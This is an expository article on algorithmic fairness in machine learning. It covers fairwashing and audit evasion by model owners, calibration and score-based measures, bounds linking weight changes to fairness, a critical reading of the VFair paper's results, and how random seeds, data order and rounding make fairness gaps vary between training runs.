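In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues looked for such pairs of models in real data. They studied how an organization could make an unfair model look fair by "explaining" it with a simpler model that usually gives the same labels but has smaller gaps. They trained several kinds of complex model on four datasets, then fitted logistic regressions to those models' labels under a fairness constraint.

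For every fairness measure they tried, the researchers found logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the original models. These regressions still gave the same label as the original models to more than 92% of people in census income data, 96% in bank marketing data, 90% in credit card data and 81% in data about the COMPAS recidivism score. The trade-off between agreement and fairness was similar for people whose data the researchers had not used to fit the regressions.

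The income data provide the clearest evidence because the original gaps were large. The original models predicted a high income for men 16 or 17 percentage points more often than for women, so halving the gap meant a change of at least 8 points. In the credit card data, the original gaps were only 1 to 4 points, so halving them required little change. Logistic regressions without a fairness constraint agreed with the original models only slightly more often than those with one, so much of the disagreement came from replacing a complex model with a simple one.

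### Beyond the cases someone checked

The limits apply only to the cases on which someone has compared the models. Ceross and Zhu warn that agreement on an audit sample doesn't establish that two models are the same function, and that establishing this requires records of the models themselves. If two models agree on all 100 minority applicants in a random sample, they could still disagree on up to about 3% of all minority applicants, at 95% confidence.

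Small samples also distort the measured change in a gap. An absolute gap can't be negative, so random variation makes a true gap of zero look positive on average. In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the new one raises the rate in one group to 55%, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 500 people in that group and 2,000 in the other, the measured increase averages only about 3 points, because the old model's measured gap averages about 2 points instead of zero.

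A company that knows which cases an auditor has checked can change its model's fairness much more. Verma and colleagues consider a company that passes an audit with one model and then deploys another. The second model must give the audited people the same labels but can give everyone else any labels. They prove that the company can widen the demographic parity gap by at least (N − B)/s_max, where N is the number of labels it would ideally change, B is the number of people audited and s_max is the size of the larger group.

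For example, suppose two groups each have 500 people and the audited model approves half of each. To create the widest gap, the company would approve the 250 refused people in one group and refuse the 250 approved people in the other, so N is 500. Even if the auditor checks 100 well-chosen people, the company can create a gap of 80 points. In the proof, the company can use any function. When the researchers restricted it to logistic regression or a neural network, the gap widened less.

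### Same labels, different scores

Most classifiers compute a score or probability before they assign a label, and some fairness measures use these scores. Two models that assign identical labels can differ on these measures by almost any amount.

Calibration compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that among 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Fairness researchers also examine calibration within each group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures whether average outcomes differ between groups among people with the same score.

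Suppose 80% of applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay, and a model gives every applicant a repayment probability of 80%. A second model gives 80% to everyone in group A and 99% to everyone in group B. If the cut-off is 50%, both models approve everyone, so their labels are the same, as are any gaps between groups calculated from those labels. But the first model is calibrated in both groups, while the second overstates group B's chance of repayment by 19 percentage points.

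The variance of the losses, which measures how unevenly a model's errors are spread over people, also changes. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For a default in group B, the log loss is 1.61 under the first model and 4.61 under the second, and the variance of the losses in that group rises from 0.31 to 3.38. If the lender later moves the cut-off to 90%, it will approve everyone in group B and no one in group A under the second model, but no one in either group under the first.

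Developers often change scores this way on purpose, for example through temperature scaling, which multiplies a model's raw scores by one positive number before turning them into probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that this makes the probabilities more or less extreme but keeps the labels in the same order, so the top label and the accuracy stay the same. It also proves that no other linear adjustment of the scores always preserves the predicted label.

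Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, fitted a separate temperature for each of two groups on seven datasets. The predicted labels, accuracy and a label-based fairness measure did not change. Calibration error fell on all seven datasets, while a probability-based version of the fairness measure improved on four and got worse on three. The effects were small, with calibration error falling by at most 2.3% of its value and the probability-based measure changing by less than 5%.

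During training, a model's labels can even become more accurate while its scores get worse. When Guo and colleagues trained a deep network on CIFAR-100, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test log loss got worse. Only identical scores guarantee identical score-based gaps, and Hardt and colleagues' definition of an oblivious measure covers that case too.

### From weights to fairness

A small change in scores affects label-based fairness only if it changes decisions near the cut-off, as *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues use this idea in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) to connect a model's parameters to its fairness. They wanted to know how much differential privacy could change fairness, since it adds random noise during training or to the finished weights so that a published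 model reveals little about any one person in the training data.

In their setting, a model h gives each possible label a score and predicts the label with the highest one. The confidence margin is the score of the true label y minus the highest score of any other label:

ρ(h, x, y) = h(x, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of h(x, y′)

The margin is positive if the prediction is right, negative if it is wrong, and close to zero if the model was almost undecided. The main assumption is that moving the parameters changes each margin by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved:

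|ρ(h, x, y) − ρ(h′, x, y)| ≤ L(x, y) · ‖h − h′‖

For linear models, L is twice the length of the input vector x. Smooth neural networks also satisfy the assumption if their parameters stay within a closed, bounded region, although L can be very large.

A prediction can switch between right and wrong only if its margin reaches zero, which requires L · ‖h − h′‖ to be at least as large as |ρ|. Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how many people this can affect. For any group a,

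|accuracy_a(h) − accuracy_a(h′)| ≤ (average of L/|ρ(h)| in group a) · ‖h − h′‖

provided that the average is finite. The group can be any set of people. Among people who would repay, accuracy is the true positive rate, so the result also covers equal opportunity. It extends to equalized odds and, with two labels, to demographic parity. Mangold and colleagues define the fairness level F_k as the difference between group k's rate and the rate for the whole population, and they prove that

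|F_k(h) − F_k(h′)| ≤ χ_k(h) · ‖h − h′‖

For accuracy, χ_k is the average of L/|ρ| over everyone plus the average of the same quantity over group k. A bound of this form is called a Lipschitz property, and this one is "pointwise" because the multiplier depends on the model h.

Groups with small margins get weaker guarantees. Suppose L is 2 for everyone and the two models are 0.05 apart. If all the margins in a group are 2 in size, the group's accuracy can change by at most 5 percentage points. If they are all 0.2, the limit is 50 percentage points. Both limits are loose because no margin can change by more than 0.1, so no prediction changes in either group. The paper includes a refinement in which people whose predictions cannot change add nothing to the limit.

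The researchers calculated their limits for logistic regression with noise added to the finished weights. On celebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with about 182,000 training examples, fairness could change by at most about 0.10 with 99% probability. On folktables, a census dataset with about 1.5 million training examples, the limit was below 0.003. The limits are tighter with more data because the same level of privacy then requires less noise. In 100 sampled noisy models, the actual changes were smaller than the limits.

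The converse of the theorem is false, because models with similar fairness can have very different parameters. The weights of the original two-neuron network and its swapped version are about 4.7 apart, more than the length of either weight vector, yet the two networks have identical gaps. Equal gaps don't imply equal predictions either, as the bank example showed. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose audits in which the auditor looks for all the models in a given class with the same demographic parity gap as the current one, so that the owner can switch between them without changing the audited result.

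If a group's fairness level changes by some amount, the parameters must have moved by at least that amount divided by χ_k. Mangold and colleagues conclude that making a model much fairer requires changing it a lot. But when many people are close to the cut-off, χ_k is large and a small change in the parameters may be enough. If the 40 refused minority applicants had all scored just above the cut-off, a slight change in the parameters could have produced the 40-point gap.

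The theorem uses the distance between parameter vectors, not their cosine similarity. Neural networks trained from different random starts are usually too far apart for the theorem to help. Two orthogonal weight vectors of equal length are about 1.4 times that length apart, and at that distance the theorem's limit will usually exceed 100 points, which rules nothing out.

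## An experiment comparing fairness-trained models with their baseline

Networks with nearly orthogonal weights can have very similar or very different fairness gaps, so researchers have to measure both the weights and the gaps. Wang and colleagues measured both in their NeurIPS 2024 paper introducing the fairness intervention VFair. They compared VFair and two rival methods with a network trained by ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM). On celebrity photographs, the VFair and ERM networks gave the same label about 95% of the time, although their weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.15.

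Wang and colleagues concluded that similar predictions don't require similar weights, and their figures support this. They also took the low cosine as a sign that VFair had explored a larger range of models and so found a fairer one, but the figures give little support for that.

### Training for fairness without group labels

Developers often don't know the race or sex of the people in their training data, because laws or privacy concerns prevent them from collecting this information. VFair and the two competing methods, DRO and ARL, are designed for this situation. All three are meant to achieve Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which gives priority to the worst-off group.

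The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) expresses Rawlsian fairness as minimizing the variance of the groups' results, but describes the aim of Rawlsian fairness as making the worst group's result as good as possible. These goals can conflict. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% in the worst group and from 80% to 90% in the best, the worst group gains but the gap grows from 10 to 15 points. Wang and colleagues mainly try to narrow the gap without lowering overall accuracy.

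Hashimoto and colleagues applied distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to this problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). DRO requires only one fact about the groups, a lower bound on the smallest group's share of the data. Li, Yao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on VFair, explain in *Alpha and Prejudice* why that helps. If every group contains at least 100 of 1,000 people, no group's average loss can exceed the average of the 100 largest losses. Reducing the largest losses therefore also limits the average loss of the worst-off group, even when its members are unknown.

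Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) doesn't require the bound. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti et al., 2020) proposed the method, which trains a second network, the adversary, alongside the main one. The adversary gives more weight to examples in recognizable regions of the data where the main network does badly. In tests on three datasets, ARL improved the ranking of cases within the worst-off groups, and on two of the datasets it also improved the overall ranking.

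### How VFair evens out the losses

VFair starts from the observation that if every person has the same loss, every group has the same average loss, however one draws the groups. Let μ be the average loss over the training examples and σ the standard deviation of the losses. VFair's objective is

minimize σ(θ) subject to μ(θ) ≤ δ

If δ is the lowest average loss any model in the class can reach, VFair searches the best-fitting models for the one with the most even losses. If δ is slightly higher, VFair searches a Rashomon set defined by average loss instead of error rate.

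Without the limit on μ, a useless model that predicts a 50% chance for everyone would rank best. Its squared loss is 0.25 on every case, so its losses have no spread. Wang and colleagues call this a uniform model.

They prove that the largest gap between groups' average losses is at most a constant times σ, but they acknowledge that the bound is loose. With 1,000 examples, the constant is about 700,000. A much tighter limit exists for two groups with shares p_a and p_b. The variance between the groups can't exceed the total variance of the losses, so

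|loss_a − loss_b| ≤ σ / √(p_a p_b)

The limit is 2σ for groups of equal size and about 3.3σ if one group has 10% of the people. It applies to average losses, not to accuracy.

Penalizing the spread of losses was not new. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) had already connected the variance of losses to differences between groups, and found that a penalty could halve the variance without a significant drop in accuracy. VFair differs in giving the average loss priority over the spread. It does this at every training step, where it moves the parameters against the combined gradient

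λ∇μ + ∇σ

Here ∇μ and ∇σ are the directions in which the average loss and the spread rise fastest. VFair recalculates the weight λ at each step as the larger of two numbers:

λ₁ = 1 − (∇μ · ∇σ) / ‖∇μ‖²

λ₂ = μ / σ

λ₁ is meant to keep the average loss falling. Suppose ∇μ is (1, 0) and ∇σ is (−1, 2). A step against ∇σ alone would reduce the spread but raise the average loss. Here λ₁ is 2, so the combined gradient is 2 × (1, 0) + (−1, 2) = (1, 2). Its first component equals that of ∇μ, so for small steps the average loss falls as fast as in ordinary training, and the spread falls too.

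The term λ₂ is meant to prevent negative weights. Wang and colleagues show that the combined gradient gives an example with loss ℓ the weight λ + (ℓ − μ)/σ. If λ were too small, examples the model already fits well would get negative weights, and training would increase their losses. When λ equals μ/σ, the weight simplifies to ℓ/σ, so every example counts in proportion to its loss. VFair therefore focuses on the examples the model gets most wrong, as DRO and ARL do.

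When Wang and colleagues trained models on a law school dataset, using λ₂ along with λ₁ raised average accuracy from 45% to 85%. With λ₁ alone, training often ended near a uniform model.

To decide when to stop training, they trained an ERM model until it converged and then, for each fairness method, kept the model from the epoch (one pass through the training data) whose average loss was nearest to the ERM model's. This makes the comparison fairer, but even the nearest loss can be far from the ERM model's. The networks may also have trained for different lengths of time, which can change the cosine similarity of their weights whether or not their fairness differs.

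### Similar predictions from different weights

Wang and colleagues compared weights and predictions on three datasets. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. Law School comes from a national study of who passes the bar exam. For both datasets, they used a network with an embedding layer and two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For the photographs in CelebA, they used ResNet18, a much larger image-recognition network. They excluded ARL's adversary so that all the networks had the same structure.

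| | Method | Cosine similarity with ERM | Agreement with ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | VFair | 0.9955 | 96.55% |
| | ARL | 0.9957 | 97.45% |
| | DRO | 0.2956 | 32.75% |
| Law School | VFair | 0.5839 | 95.91% |
| | ARL | 0.6106 | 95.61% |
| | DRO | 0.1693 | 37.19% |
| CelebA | VFair | 0.1474 | 94.62% |
| | ARL | 0.1886 | 95.41% |
| | DRO | 0.1663 | 66.47% |

The angle between the weights of the VFair and ERM networks was about 5 degrees on Adult, 54 degrees on Law School and 82 degrees on CelebA. The agreement between their predictions fell only from 96.55% to 94.62%. One would expect this if much of the difference in weights comes from parameter symmetries or other directions that barely affect the output.

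High accuracy alone does not explain the high agreement. On Law School, both networks were right about 85% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 75% of cases if their mistakes had been unrelated. They agreed on about 96%, so they must have made most of the same mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also write that VFair differs more from ERM than the other methods do, which the measurements only partly support. VFair's weights were further from ERM's than ARL's were by only 0.0002 on Adult, 0.03 on Law School and 0.04 on CelebA. On Adult and Law School, DRO's weights were further from ERM's than VFair's were. On Law School, VFair's predictions were closer to ERM's than ARL's were.

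### Problems with the DRO figures

The DRO results are inconsistent with each other. Two models' disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, so their agreement must be at least the sum of their accuracies minus 100%. The reported agreement between DRO and ERM is below this minimum on all three datasets.

| | ERM accuracy | DRO accuracy | Minimum agreement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
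| Adult | 84.67% | 74.39% | 59.06% | 32.75% |
| Law School | 85.59% | 59.76% | 45.35% | 37.19% |
| CelebA | 92.80% | 83.97% | 76.77% | 66.47% |

One possible explanation is that the agreement figures come from different training runs than the accuracy figures, which are averages over ten runs. On Adult, DRO's accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 10 points, and its losses had a variance of zero. A model with 74% accuracy and no variation in its losses must give everyone a probability close to 50%. A tiny change in such a model can flip nearly every label, so one run could agree with ERM far less than another. But the DRO network would need an accuracy of 48% or less to match the reported agreement.

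Another possibility is that "prediction similarity", which the paper does not define, means something other than the share of matching labels. If so, the figures for ARL and VFair also mean something different. Those figures pass the same test, but the test is easy to pass because on Adult it requires an agreement of only about 69% for both methods.

The classification results for COMPAS, the recidivism data, contain a clearer error. They list DRO with an overall accuracy of 24.97% and a worst-group accuracy of 25.05%, which is impossible because the worst group's accuracy can't exceed the overall accuracy. The same two numbers appear in the regression results as squared errors, so someone probably copied them into the wrong table.

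DRO's objective helps explain why it can end up near a uniform model, as it apparently did on Adult. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, DRO minimizes

C · √(average of max(ℓ − η, 0)²) + η, where C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

over both the model and the number η. Here ℓ is the loss on each case and α is the lower bound on the smallest group's share. If α is 10%, C is about 12.8, so large losses are very costly. Consider a model that is right about 85% of cases and always fully confident. Under squared loss its best value is 1, while a model that predicts 50% for everyone gets 0.25. By this standard the useless model is better. The low cosine on Adult therefore probably comes from a network that had largely stopped predicting. The Law School and CelebA networks were not uniform, because their losses varied widely from case to case, but DRO was about 26 and 9 points less accurate than ERM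 on those datasets. None of the three cosines shows how far the weights move when a fairness intervention preserves accuracy.

### Fairness barely changed in classification

Wang and colleagues trained each classifier ten times and compared VFair with ERM. The p-values give the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods had the same true average. The table lists accuracy and MUD in percent, and the variance of the losses multiplied by 100.

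| | Measure | ERM | ARL | VFair | p-value, VFair against ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 84.67 | 84.60 | 84.74 | 0.08 |
| | MUD | 16.13 | 16.17 | 15.71 | 0.24 |
| | Loss variance | 33.89 | 36.18 | 8.17 | 0 |
| Law School | Accuracy | 85.59 | 85.27 | 85.40 | 0.62 |
| | MUD | 12.08 | 11.52 | 11.00 | 0.32 |
| | Loss variance | 36.95 | 37.95 | 6.29 | 0 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy | 66.70 | 66.65 | 66.80 | 0.66 |
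| | MUD | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.25 | 0.10 |
| | Loss variance | 15.63 | 14.42 | 1.86 | 0 |
| CelebA | Accuracy | 92.80 | 93.26 | 93.43 | not reported |
| | MUD | 3.64 | 4.02 | 2.74 | not reported |
| | Loss variance | 40.08 | 37.38 | 11.70 | not reported |

VFair greatly reduced the variance of the losses, but none of the changes in MUD for which Wang and colleagues report a p-value was significant at the 5% level. The changes in the worst group's accuracy were not significant either, with p-values between 0.24 and 0.54.

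Most of the p-values match what an ordinary t-test gives for the published averages and standard deviations. The exception is Adult accuracy, where the test gives about 0.75 and the paper reports 0.08, though neither value is significant. The loss variance on Law School is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 19.35 for what appears to be the same version of VFair.

VFair may have had an effect even though the differences weren't significant. On Law School, the MUD of the ERM networks had a standard deviation of 2.74 points between runs. With ten runs per method, an improvement needed to be about 2.2 points to be significant. The observed improvement was 1.08 points, which is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 1.1-point increase in MUD to a 3.3-point reduction.

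CelebA has the most promising results. VFair reduced MUD by a quarter and was slightly more accurate than ERM. The improvement was larger when Wang and colleagues replaced accuracy with the F1-score. This metric ignores correctly rejected cases, so it suits tasks where most answers are "no". The gap between groups in F1-score fell from 19.39 to 14.39 points under VFair but rose to 20.14 under ARL. Without standard deviations, however, readers can't tell how much of this is due to chance.

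In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe the gains in classification as limited, because making losses more even changes accuracy only if it moves people across the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues also tested MMPF, which has access to group labels during training, and it found fairer models of similar accuracy. On Adult, it was 85.33% accurate with a MUD of 12.78 points, beating both ERM and VFair on both measures. On COMPAS, it was 66.39% accurate, only 0.3 points below ERM, and reduced MUD from 7.15 to 2.15 points. VFair did not find these models, and access to group labels probably mattered more than how widely it searched.

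### Did VFair explore a larger range of models?

Wang and colleagues suggest that VFair's distance from ERM shows that it "may explore a larger model space" and so perform better. They add that their classifiers' improved fairness proves that VFair can reach different solutions and settle on a fairer one. ARL's results on CelebA count against this, because its weights were nearly as far from ERM's as VFair's were, with a cosine of 0.1886, but its MUD rose from 3.64 to 4.02 points. A low cosine can therefore accompany either a larger or a smaller gap.

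VFair reduced the variance of the losses by 71% to 83% on the three datasets in the weight comparison, while ARL increased it slightly on two of them and reduced it by 7% on CelebA. Yet the two methods' cosines were similar on every dataset. The cosines depended much more on the dataset and the network than on whether the method had evened out the losses.

On the Adult dataset, VFair reduced the variance of the losses from 33.89 to 8.17 while barely changing the direction of the weights. The cosine similarity between its weights and those of the ERM baseline was 0.9955, and the two models predicted the same label for 96.55% of examples.

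A calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 15% of people and gives everyone a score of either z or −z. Its log loss is z higher for the people it gets wrong, so the variance of the losses is 0.15 × 0.85 × z². Halving every score leaves the predicted labels unchanged but divides this variance by four, which is close to the reduction on Adult.

In a linear model, halving all the parameters would have this effect and leave the cosine with the original model at exactly 1. In a network, halving only the output weights and bias would have the same effect. If these make up 3% of the squared length of the parameter vector, the cosine with the original network is still 0.996.

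VFair probably did more than rescale the scores, since some labels changed. If z started at 1.63, which gives a variance of 0.34, halving z would also raise the average loss from 0.42 to 0.49, and VFair tries to prevent such increases. But the example shows that the quantity VFair minimizes can change a lot without changing the cosine much.

Wang and colleagues do not report the cosine between two ERM networks from different training runs, which is needed to interpret the cosines they do report. If two ERM networks on CelebA also had a cosine of about 0.15, normal variation between runs would be enough to explain VFair's 0.1474. If they had a cosine of 0.9, VFair would have affected the weights, but might not have made the model fairer.

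The paper also doesn't say whether the compared networks started from the same weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that independently trained networks are usually far apart and unaligned in weight space. The ERM, ARL and VFair networks on Adult have cosines above 0.99, so they probably started from the same weights. On CelebA, the low cosines could come from different starting weights or from long training after a shared start.

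The scale factors in a ResNet's batch normalization layers usually all begin at 1, so the weight vectors of two independent ResNets point partly in the same direction. A cosine somewhat above zero therefore doesn't show that the two networks started from the same weights.

A simple control would be to train two ERM networks for each VFair network, all from the same starting weights but with different data orders for the ERM pair, and compare the three at a similar stage of training. The cosine between the two ERM networks' weights would measure how far weights drift without fairness training. There would be evidence that VFair affects the weights only if the VFair networks were reliably further from the ERM networks than the ERM networks were from each other. Researchers would still have to check whether the more distant networks were fairer.

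### Fairness improved more in regression

Wang and colleagues got better results when they measured fairness by squared error instead of accuracy. In two of their five regression datasets, the networks predicted a quantity, which was the crime rate in Communities & Crime and a person's age from a photograph in AgeDB. In the other three, they predicted the usual yes-or-no outcome as a number between 0 and 1. The table gives mean squared errors multiplied by 100, so predicting 0.5 for every yes-or-no outcome would give an error of 25.

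| | Average error: ERM | VFair | MUD: ERM | VFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.37 | 11.49 | 10.83 | 9.92 |
| Law School | 12.88 | 12.95 | 7.33 | 6.63 |
| COMPAS | 23.08 | 23.15 | 2.50 | 0.93 |
| Communities & Crime | 41.15 | 41.17 | 106.56 | 104.54 |
| AgeDB | 4.25 | 3.57 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

VFair narrowed the gap significantly on Law School (by about 10%) and COMPAS (by about 63%), with no significant change in average error. Judging by the published standard deviations, the 8% reduction on Adult is also significant. The gap did not narrow significantly on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the very small size of some of the 16 groups in Communities & Crime and to the ERM model's already small gap on AgeDB.

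VFair also did well against two regression methods that use group labels, which VFair does not. On Law School, those methods had gaps of 6.77 and 16.68, and both had higher average errors than VFair. This supports the paper's main claim that a method without group labels can sometimes make regression fairer with almost no increase in average error.

The COMPAS result should be read with some caution because an error of 23 is only slightly better than predicting 0.5 for everyone. VFair also reduced the variance of the squared errors there from 3.23 to 0.47. When all the errors are close to 0.25, groups can't differ much, so the smaller gap may partly reflect predictions that cluster around 0.5. VFair's average error was almost the same as ERM's, though, so making the losses more even did not worsen the overall fit.

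In another test, Wang and colleagues split people into 4, 10 or 20 random groups, repeated this 100 times and ranked ERM, ARL and VFair by the gaps in prediction error between groups. VFair almost always had the smallest gap, largely because its loss variance is low. Random groups differ only by chance, and the typical size of their differences is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. Real groups can differ systematically, so the results for race and sex are more informative.

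A link between weights and fairness would be easiest to study in the regression models, because their fairness measurably improved. However, Wang and colleagues relate their weight comparison to the classification results and give no separate cosines for the regression models. The paper therefore never compares a statistically significant reduction in a fairness gap with a measured change in weights.

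### Fairer models that stay close to the original

Other experiments show that a fairness intervention can work without changing most of the weights. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), researchers retrained only the last layer of an already trained network. They tested this on CelebA and averaged the results over 20 trials.

| What they retrained | Accuracy on test data | Equalized odds gap on training data | Equalized odds gap on test data |
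|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, no fairness method | 91.3% | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| Last layer, reweighted data | 90.8% | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| Last layer, fairness penalty | 90.1% | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Whole network, fairness penalty | 91.4% | 0.000 | 0.499 |

Reweighting the data reduced the test gap by more than a third, and a fairness penalty reduced it by more than half, while accuracy fell by about 1 point or less. The networks in the first three rows can share every weight outside the last layer, so their cosine similarity should be high unless the last layer makes up a large part of the parameter vector's squared length.

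The network that could change all its weights had the largest test gap. It learned the training data perfectly, so the penalty had no gap to reduce there, but its mistakes on new photographs were very uneven. Changing all the weights allowed the widest range of models, including every model that retraining the last layer could reach. A wider range helps only if the training method can identify a model that will be fair on new data.

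*On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) studies a more direct way of changing weights. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning, θ_task − θ_base. A developer can scale this vector and add it to the original weights, which moves the model a known distance in a known direction. Adding task vectors did not consistently worsen fairness between subgroups compared with full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

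The effect of a fairness intervention can also be measured by how much it changes a model's scores, rather than its weights. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) presents COMMOD, a method for making an existing model fairer while keeping its scores as close as possible to the original ones. It does this by penalizing the squared difference between the old and new scores. On the Law School data, COMMOD's scores stayed closer to the original model's than those of adversarial debiasing, which has no such penalty, at similar levels of accuracy and demographic parity. Adversarial debiasing also shifted the scores of people whose labels it didn't change.

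## How much fairness changes when a model is simply retrained

When a developer retrains a network on the same data and changes only the random seed, accuracy usually stays about the same, but the fairness gap can change by several percentage points. An intervention that appears to narrow the gap by two points may therefore have had no effect. For example, VFair's improvement on the Law School data was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

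### Fifty runs of one small network

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Prakhar Ganesh, Hongyan Chang, Martin Strobel and Reza Shokri looked for the source of this variation. Their main task was ACSIncome, which uses 2018 survey data on 195,665 Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They repeated the experiments by predicting who has a job in ACSEmployment and who is smiling in CelebA photographs. All the experiments measured fairness between women and men. The network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons and trained for 300 epochs, and every run used the same split into training and test data.

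The main fairness measure was average odds, the mean of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. A bank's model with gaps of 15 and 10 points would score 12.5.

Ordinary runs differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training examples, which are reshuffled at every epoch. The researchers trained 50 networks with both varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying and 50 with only the data order varying. When both varied, average odds ranged from roughly 6 to 9 points, while the F1-score stayed between about 79% and 80%. The range of average odds was about as wide when only the data order varied, but much narrower when only the starting weights did.

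The researchers also tracked average odds from epoch 100, when accuracy had already settled, to epoch 300. They calculated how strongly the resulting curves correlated between pairs of runs.

| | Same data order, different starting weights | Same starting weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Networks that saw the examples in the same order became fairer and less fair at the same epochs, even though they started from different weights. When networks started from the same weights but saw the examples in different orders, their changes in fairness were unrelated. The results were similar for demographic parity, equal opportunity and a larger network. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, weakened the pattern somewhat. At a dropout rate of 30% on ACSIncome, the correlation was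 0.80 between networks with the same data order and 0.13 between networks with the same starting weights.

These results suggest that weight distance is a poor guide to fairness. Fort and colleagues found that networks from different random starts usually end up with nearly orthogonal weights. A shared start gives the neurons a common order. If that held here, the networks with the most different weights had nearly the same fairness gap, while those with more similar weights had unrelated gaps.

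This is an inference, because the study did not measure weight distance. After 300 epochs, the networks with a shared start may also have moved far apart, as some of Hepburn and colleagues' simple networks did. Both kinds of pair would then have a low cosine similarity, so it could not distinguish the pairs with matching gaps from the others. Aligning the neurons before comparing the weights might help. The researchers suggest that separate runs may reach essentially the same solution in reordered and rescaled forms, which would explain why the starting weights matter so little.

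### Small groups and recent batches

Predictions are less stable for groups with few training examples. In ACSIncome, women earning over $50,000 are the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. After epoch 100, the share of these women whose predicted label changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. A network's predictions were also least certain for these women under two methods of estimating uncertainty.

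Only these women count toward the true positive rate for women, so their unstable predictions have a large effect on the fairness gap. Average odds kept fluctuating even in one run that the researchers extended to 3,000 epochs.

The fluctuations depend mostly on the examples the network trained on most recently. A network learns from one small batch of examples at a time, here 128 people, and an epoch, or one pass through the training data, has 1,070 batches for ACSIncome. The researchers took 1,000 saved networks from various points in 50 runs and trained them all on the same short sequence of batches. They chose batches from the end of an epoch that had left a separate network unusually fair or unfair. As the sequence got longer, the 1,000 networks converged on a similarly low or high fairness gap, whatever their earlier training. Most of the convergence happened within 200 batches, less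 than a fifth of an epoch.

A developer can change a model's fairness by deliberately choosing the order of its training data. The researchers took 50 trained networks and trained each for one more epoch on the same data, with a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women in the final batches and the leftover examples at the start. This one epoch changed accuracy within each group considerably, while overall accuracy fell noticeably only at extreme ratios. Using equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women reduced average odds about as much as established fairness interventions did. A ratio of one to three made the network less fair than the baseline with little effect on its F1-score. An auditor who checked only the contents of the training data would find nothing wrong, because every example was still there.

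The same finding suggests a way to estimate the spread between runs from a single run. If the latest batches largely determine the fairness gap, then the gap should vary about as much across successive epochs of one run as across the final epochs of many runs. The researchers compared 200 runs with epochs 100 to 300 of a single run and found no significant difference between the two distributions of average odds (p = 0.71). Checking 50 epochs of one run takes about one-fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs. This method relies on the network still changing late in training, so it may underestimate the spread if the developer reduces the size of the training steps toward the end, as is common.

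Data order may matter less in other settings. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that data order and starting weights had equally large effects on accuracy for data unlike the training data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times varying only the starting weights and five times varying only the data order. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 in the first case and 0.0072 in the second. Neither result concerns fairness, but they are a reason to vary both starting weights and data order when measuring how much fairness changes with retraining.

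### Different models from the same seed

Fixing the seed doesn't always make training repeatable. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors often don't add in a fixed order. Qian, Pham and colleagues, in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), measured the effect on image classifiers. They trained each of 22 fairness interventions and five baselines 16 times with the same seed, data order, starting weights and software.

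In the most extreme case, the demographic parity gap of networks trained on CelebA with a fairness intervention ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points, a difference of 12.6. The gap of one ordinary baseline, trained on a different dataset, varied by less than 0.1 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task and the method.

Small differences can still matter when there is a legal threshold. One run of a model scored 17.9% and another 20.4% on a measure of disparate impact that ranges from 0% (fairest) to 100%. A US court case had used 20% as the limit.

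Qian and colleagues also compared the interventions with their baselines on seven bias measures. In 14 of 154 comparisons, the intervention was worse on average, but a developer who trained each model only once could have found it to be better. Only 11 of 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from leading conferences between 2016 and 2020 guarded against this by using multiple identical runs.

Rounding has much less effect on a model that has finished training. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models fixed and changed only the arithmetic that computed their predictions. One model, a language model with 4 billion parameters, made 204,204 decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Standard 32-bit arithmetic on three graphics processors gave the same decisions as a more precise reference calculation. A faster, less precise format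 changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, but none of the main audit verdicts.

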